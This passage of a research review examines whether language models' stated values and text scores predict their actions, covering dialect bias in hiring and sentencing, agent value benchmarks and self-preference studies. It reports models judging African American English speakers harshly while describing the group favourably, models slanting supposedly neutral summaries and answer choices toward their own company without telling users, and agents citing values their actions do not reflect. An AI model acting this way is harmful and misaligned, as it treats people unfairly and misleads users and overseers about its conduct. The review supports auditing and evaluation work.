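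The 81–90% figure comes from 56 models, most of them open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models showed about half as much bias on average, though still more than people. The figure also describes differences between models, so if developers train all their assistants to be equally calm and agreeable, even a small bias will account for most of the remaining differences.

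Consistent answers do not rule out a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models' internal consistency was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, it fell to around zero or below. A political questionnaire in which agreeing usually counts as left-wing would have the same flaw as the unbalanced tests.

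Balancing the items is necessary but not enough. About half of Contreras's original statements were reversed, and within each trait the models answered reversed and unreversed statements fairly consistently, but their self-descriptions still did not match how they wrote.

### Favourable words and unfavourable decisions

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of models' statements with their decisions. Models read texts in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the same texts in standard American English. They then judged the writers without being told the writers' race.

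When the prompts asked about African Americans openly, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive, such as "brilliant", but when the prompts gave only a text in African American English, the strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". Across the tested models, defendants in imaginary trials were convicted 68.7% of the time if their statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. The death sentence rates for murderers were 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively.

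Hofmann and colleagues also scored the adjectives for favourability from −2 to +2, much as a sentiment classifier would. The score for open statements about the group rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The score for associations with the dialect stayed about the same, at −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5. A study that scored only the open statements would have reported clear progress.

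These models are long out of date, but the dialect effect persists. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names in otherwise identical texts, by an average of 3 percentage points. But when the same self-introduction was in African American English instead of standard English, all 19 rated the writer as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 points.

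A favourable score for a model's statements about Black people might therefore correctly predict its decisions based on applicants' names but be badly wrong about those based on their dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. The 30.5 points may overstate the effect on real applicants, because the study used only 15 introductions and added dialect features to them systematically. Hofmann and colleagues had found that texts with more dialect features evoke stronger stereotypes.

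A model's dialect bias can also depend on whether it rates texts separately or together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, with a version in each of two dialects, on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects generally grew when a model saw both versions together, much as it might see job applicants when ranking them. Training a Llama model to give both versions the same scores narrowed the gap for some traits when it rated tweets separately, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings.

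Kondapally and colleagues found that the bias got worse when they added the dialect's name to a prompt containing a tweet in that dialect. This seems to contradict the 2024 result, but Hofmann and colleagues' open questions named the group without showing any text. A model can describe a group favourably in general and still rate an individual member lower.

The type of relationship described in a prompt can reverse which variety of English a model favours. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured how strongly ten open models associate different kinds of English with adjectives such as "reliable" or "messy". All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English had more favourable associations than American English when the prompt concerned a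 prospective tenant, but less favourable ones for closer relationships, such as with a roommate. No single score for attitude to Nigerians could predict both results. However, the study measured word probabilities and did not have the models choose tenants.

None of these three 2026 studies repeats the full comparison of open statements with decisions about jobs or trials. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) comes closer. In it, GPT-4o showed little bias when answering questions but larger differences between demographic groups when it simulated people's decisions. Several of those differences were in the same direction as real behavioural differences between the groups, so some may reflect what the model has learned about people rather than which group it favours.

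The models in Törnberg's study acted as LLM judges, and 18 of the 19 rated the dialect texts as more toxic than the same messages in standard English. If a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's dialect, a judge might score them as more toxic than standard English answers with the same content.

### What agents do

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' values from the record of their actions. Its 4,335 tasks run in 394 simulated software environments, and each implicitly puts two values in conflict. For every task, psychologists checked two model solutions, one favouring each value. An LLM judge compares the agent's actions with a list of specific behaviours and scores each behaviour from 0 to 2.

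Suppose an agent has to arrange care for a user's elderly father, in a task where privacy conflicts with family loyalty. The list for privacy might have three items: whether the agent avoids opening his medical file (weight 2), whether it asks for his consent (weight 1) and whether it shares only what the carer needs (weight 1). If the agent scores 0, 1 and 2, its weighted total is 3 out of a possible 8. Loyalty is scored in the same way, and the higher score shows which value the agent favoured in that task.

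Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the two formats produced very different value profiles. Their theorem shows only that the profiles are equal when the underlying distributions of outcomes are equal, so the evidence that the profiles differ comes from the experiment.

Values also shifted with the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. A value score for GPT-5.4 measured in one coding program might therefore not hold in another. Added instructions, called "skills", had an even larger effect.

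By contrast, the 14 tested models behaved much alike under the same simple harness. Their average scores on a measure of moral values all fell between 5.94 and 6.27, and privacy ranked last or second to last for every model on a measure of everyday values. A text score would have to be very precise to predict differences this small.

The benchmark also has some of the problems of scoring text, because the judge considers what an agent pays attention to and how it interprets the evidence, as well as what it does. An agent that writes thoughtfully about privacy before opening the medical file might get some credit for the writing.

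Agents' actions do sometimes differ from the values they state. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave agents values to follow while they operated apps. The instructions generally changed the agents' actions as intended. But in some cases an agent invoked a value such as "universalism", which concerns the welfare of all people and nature, and then just clicked on a discount, so a classifier given only the explanation would have recorded a value that the action didn't reflect.

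### Nearest to a direct comparison

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models' preferences affect tasks that should be neutral, has the most relevant evidence on whether text predicts action. In one experiment, a user with a job offer asks for research on how much an interesting job matters. A judge scored the stance of the model's prose summaries from 0 (the research favours staying) to 100 (it favours leaving). All the Claude models wrote summaries more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. OpenAI's models did not favour their own company in this way.

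In another experiment, two coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but their labels named different models. On general questions, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, favoured answers labelled as Claude's, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, favoured those labelled as OpenAI's. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the "Claude Opus 3" answers 37% of the time and the "GPT-4o" answers 26% of the time, while Codex treated the two labels equally.

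The stance scores would therefore have predicted Claude's choices on both sets of questions but GPT-5.4's on only one. With two models, this is only an illustration. The results also show the limits of reading an agent's reports, because the judge found no messages to the user that mentioned bias or using the labels.

Betley and colleagues also compared numerical ratings with actions. Models rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 and were then asked to pick at random between pairs of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 picked the activities it had rated higher more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could consult a clock and to 0.14 when it could flip a virtual coin. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. So how much a preference affects a model's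 actions can depend on its tools and how long it reasons.

The ratings may also reflect what a model thinks is good for the user. For Claude Opus 4.8 at a lower reasoning setting, ratings of the user's welfare predicted its picks better than ratings of how much it liked them.

In an exploratory test, agents tried to send money with a tool that always failed. Every model tried harder for some recipients than for others, and Betley and colleagues concluded that models put in more effort for recipients they favoured. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could choose the recipient.

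These results need not conflict with Contreras's finding that self-descriptions predict almost nothing, because the two studies make different comparisons. Betley and colleagues asked whether a single model favours the things it rates highly over those it rates poorly, while Contreras asked whether models that call themselves cautious are more cautious than other models.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have scored the values or stances in many models' ordinary prose and then correlated those scores with the same models' later actions. The closest studies replace either the prose or the actions with another measure. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared models' answers about values with their ratings of possible actions. According to *GYROval*, the correlations were about 0.1 to 0.3, and another team found correlations below 0.3 between models' elicited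 values and their behaviour in a donation task. *GYROval* also reports that the STONIC study, which compared several answer formats, found a median rank correlation of 0.04 between questionnaire answers and free-text replies.

The missing test would be feasible with existing tools. A researcher could score each model's free-text answers about rent caps, recording separately how often it takes a side and which side it takes. Each model would then act as an agent for a city council and choose 10 of 100 public comments for a briefing. If half the comments supported the cap and the two sides were equally well written, the share of supportive comments among the 10 chosen would measure the model's lean in action. People would need to check a sample of the text scores, and the agent would need to repeat the task with different comments, so that the researcher could estimate how much noise lowers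 the correlation between the text scores and the agent's choices.

Contreras estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.40 across models would take about 50 models. Testing one model on 100 policies would take fewer resources, and an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. But the model might support popular policies in both its prose and its actions, as most other models would. To find out whether the text score detects anything particular to that model, researchers would have to test several models on the same policies and subtract the models' average prose and action scores for each policy before calculating the correlation.
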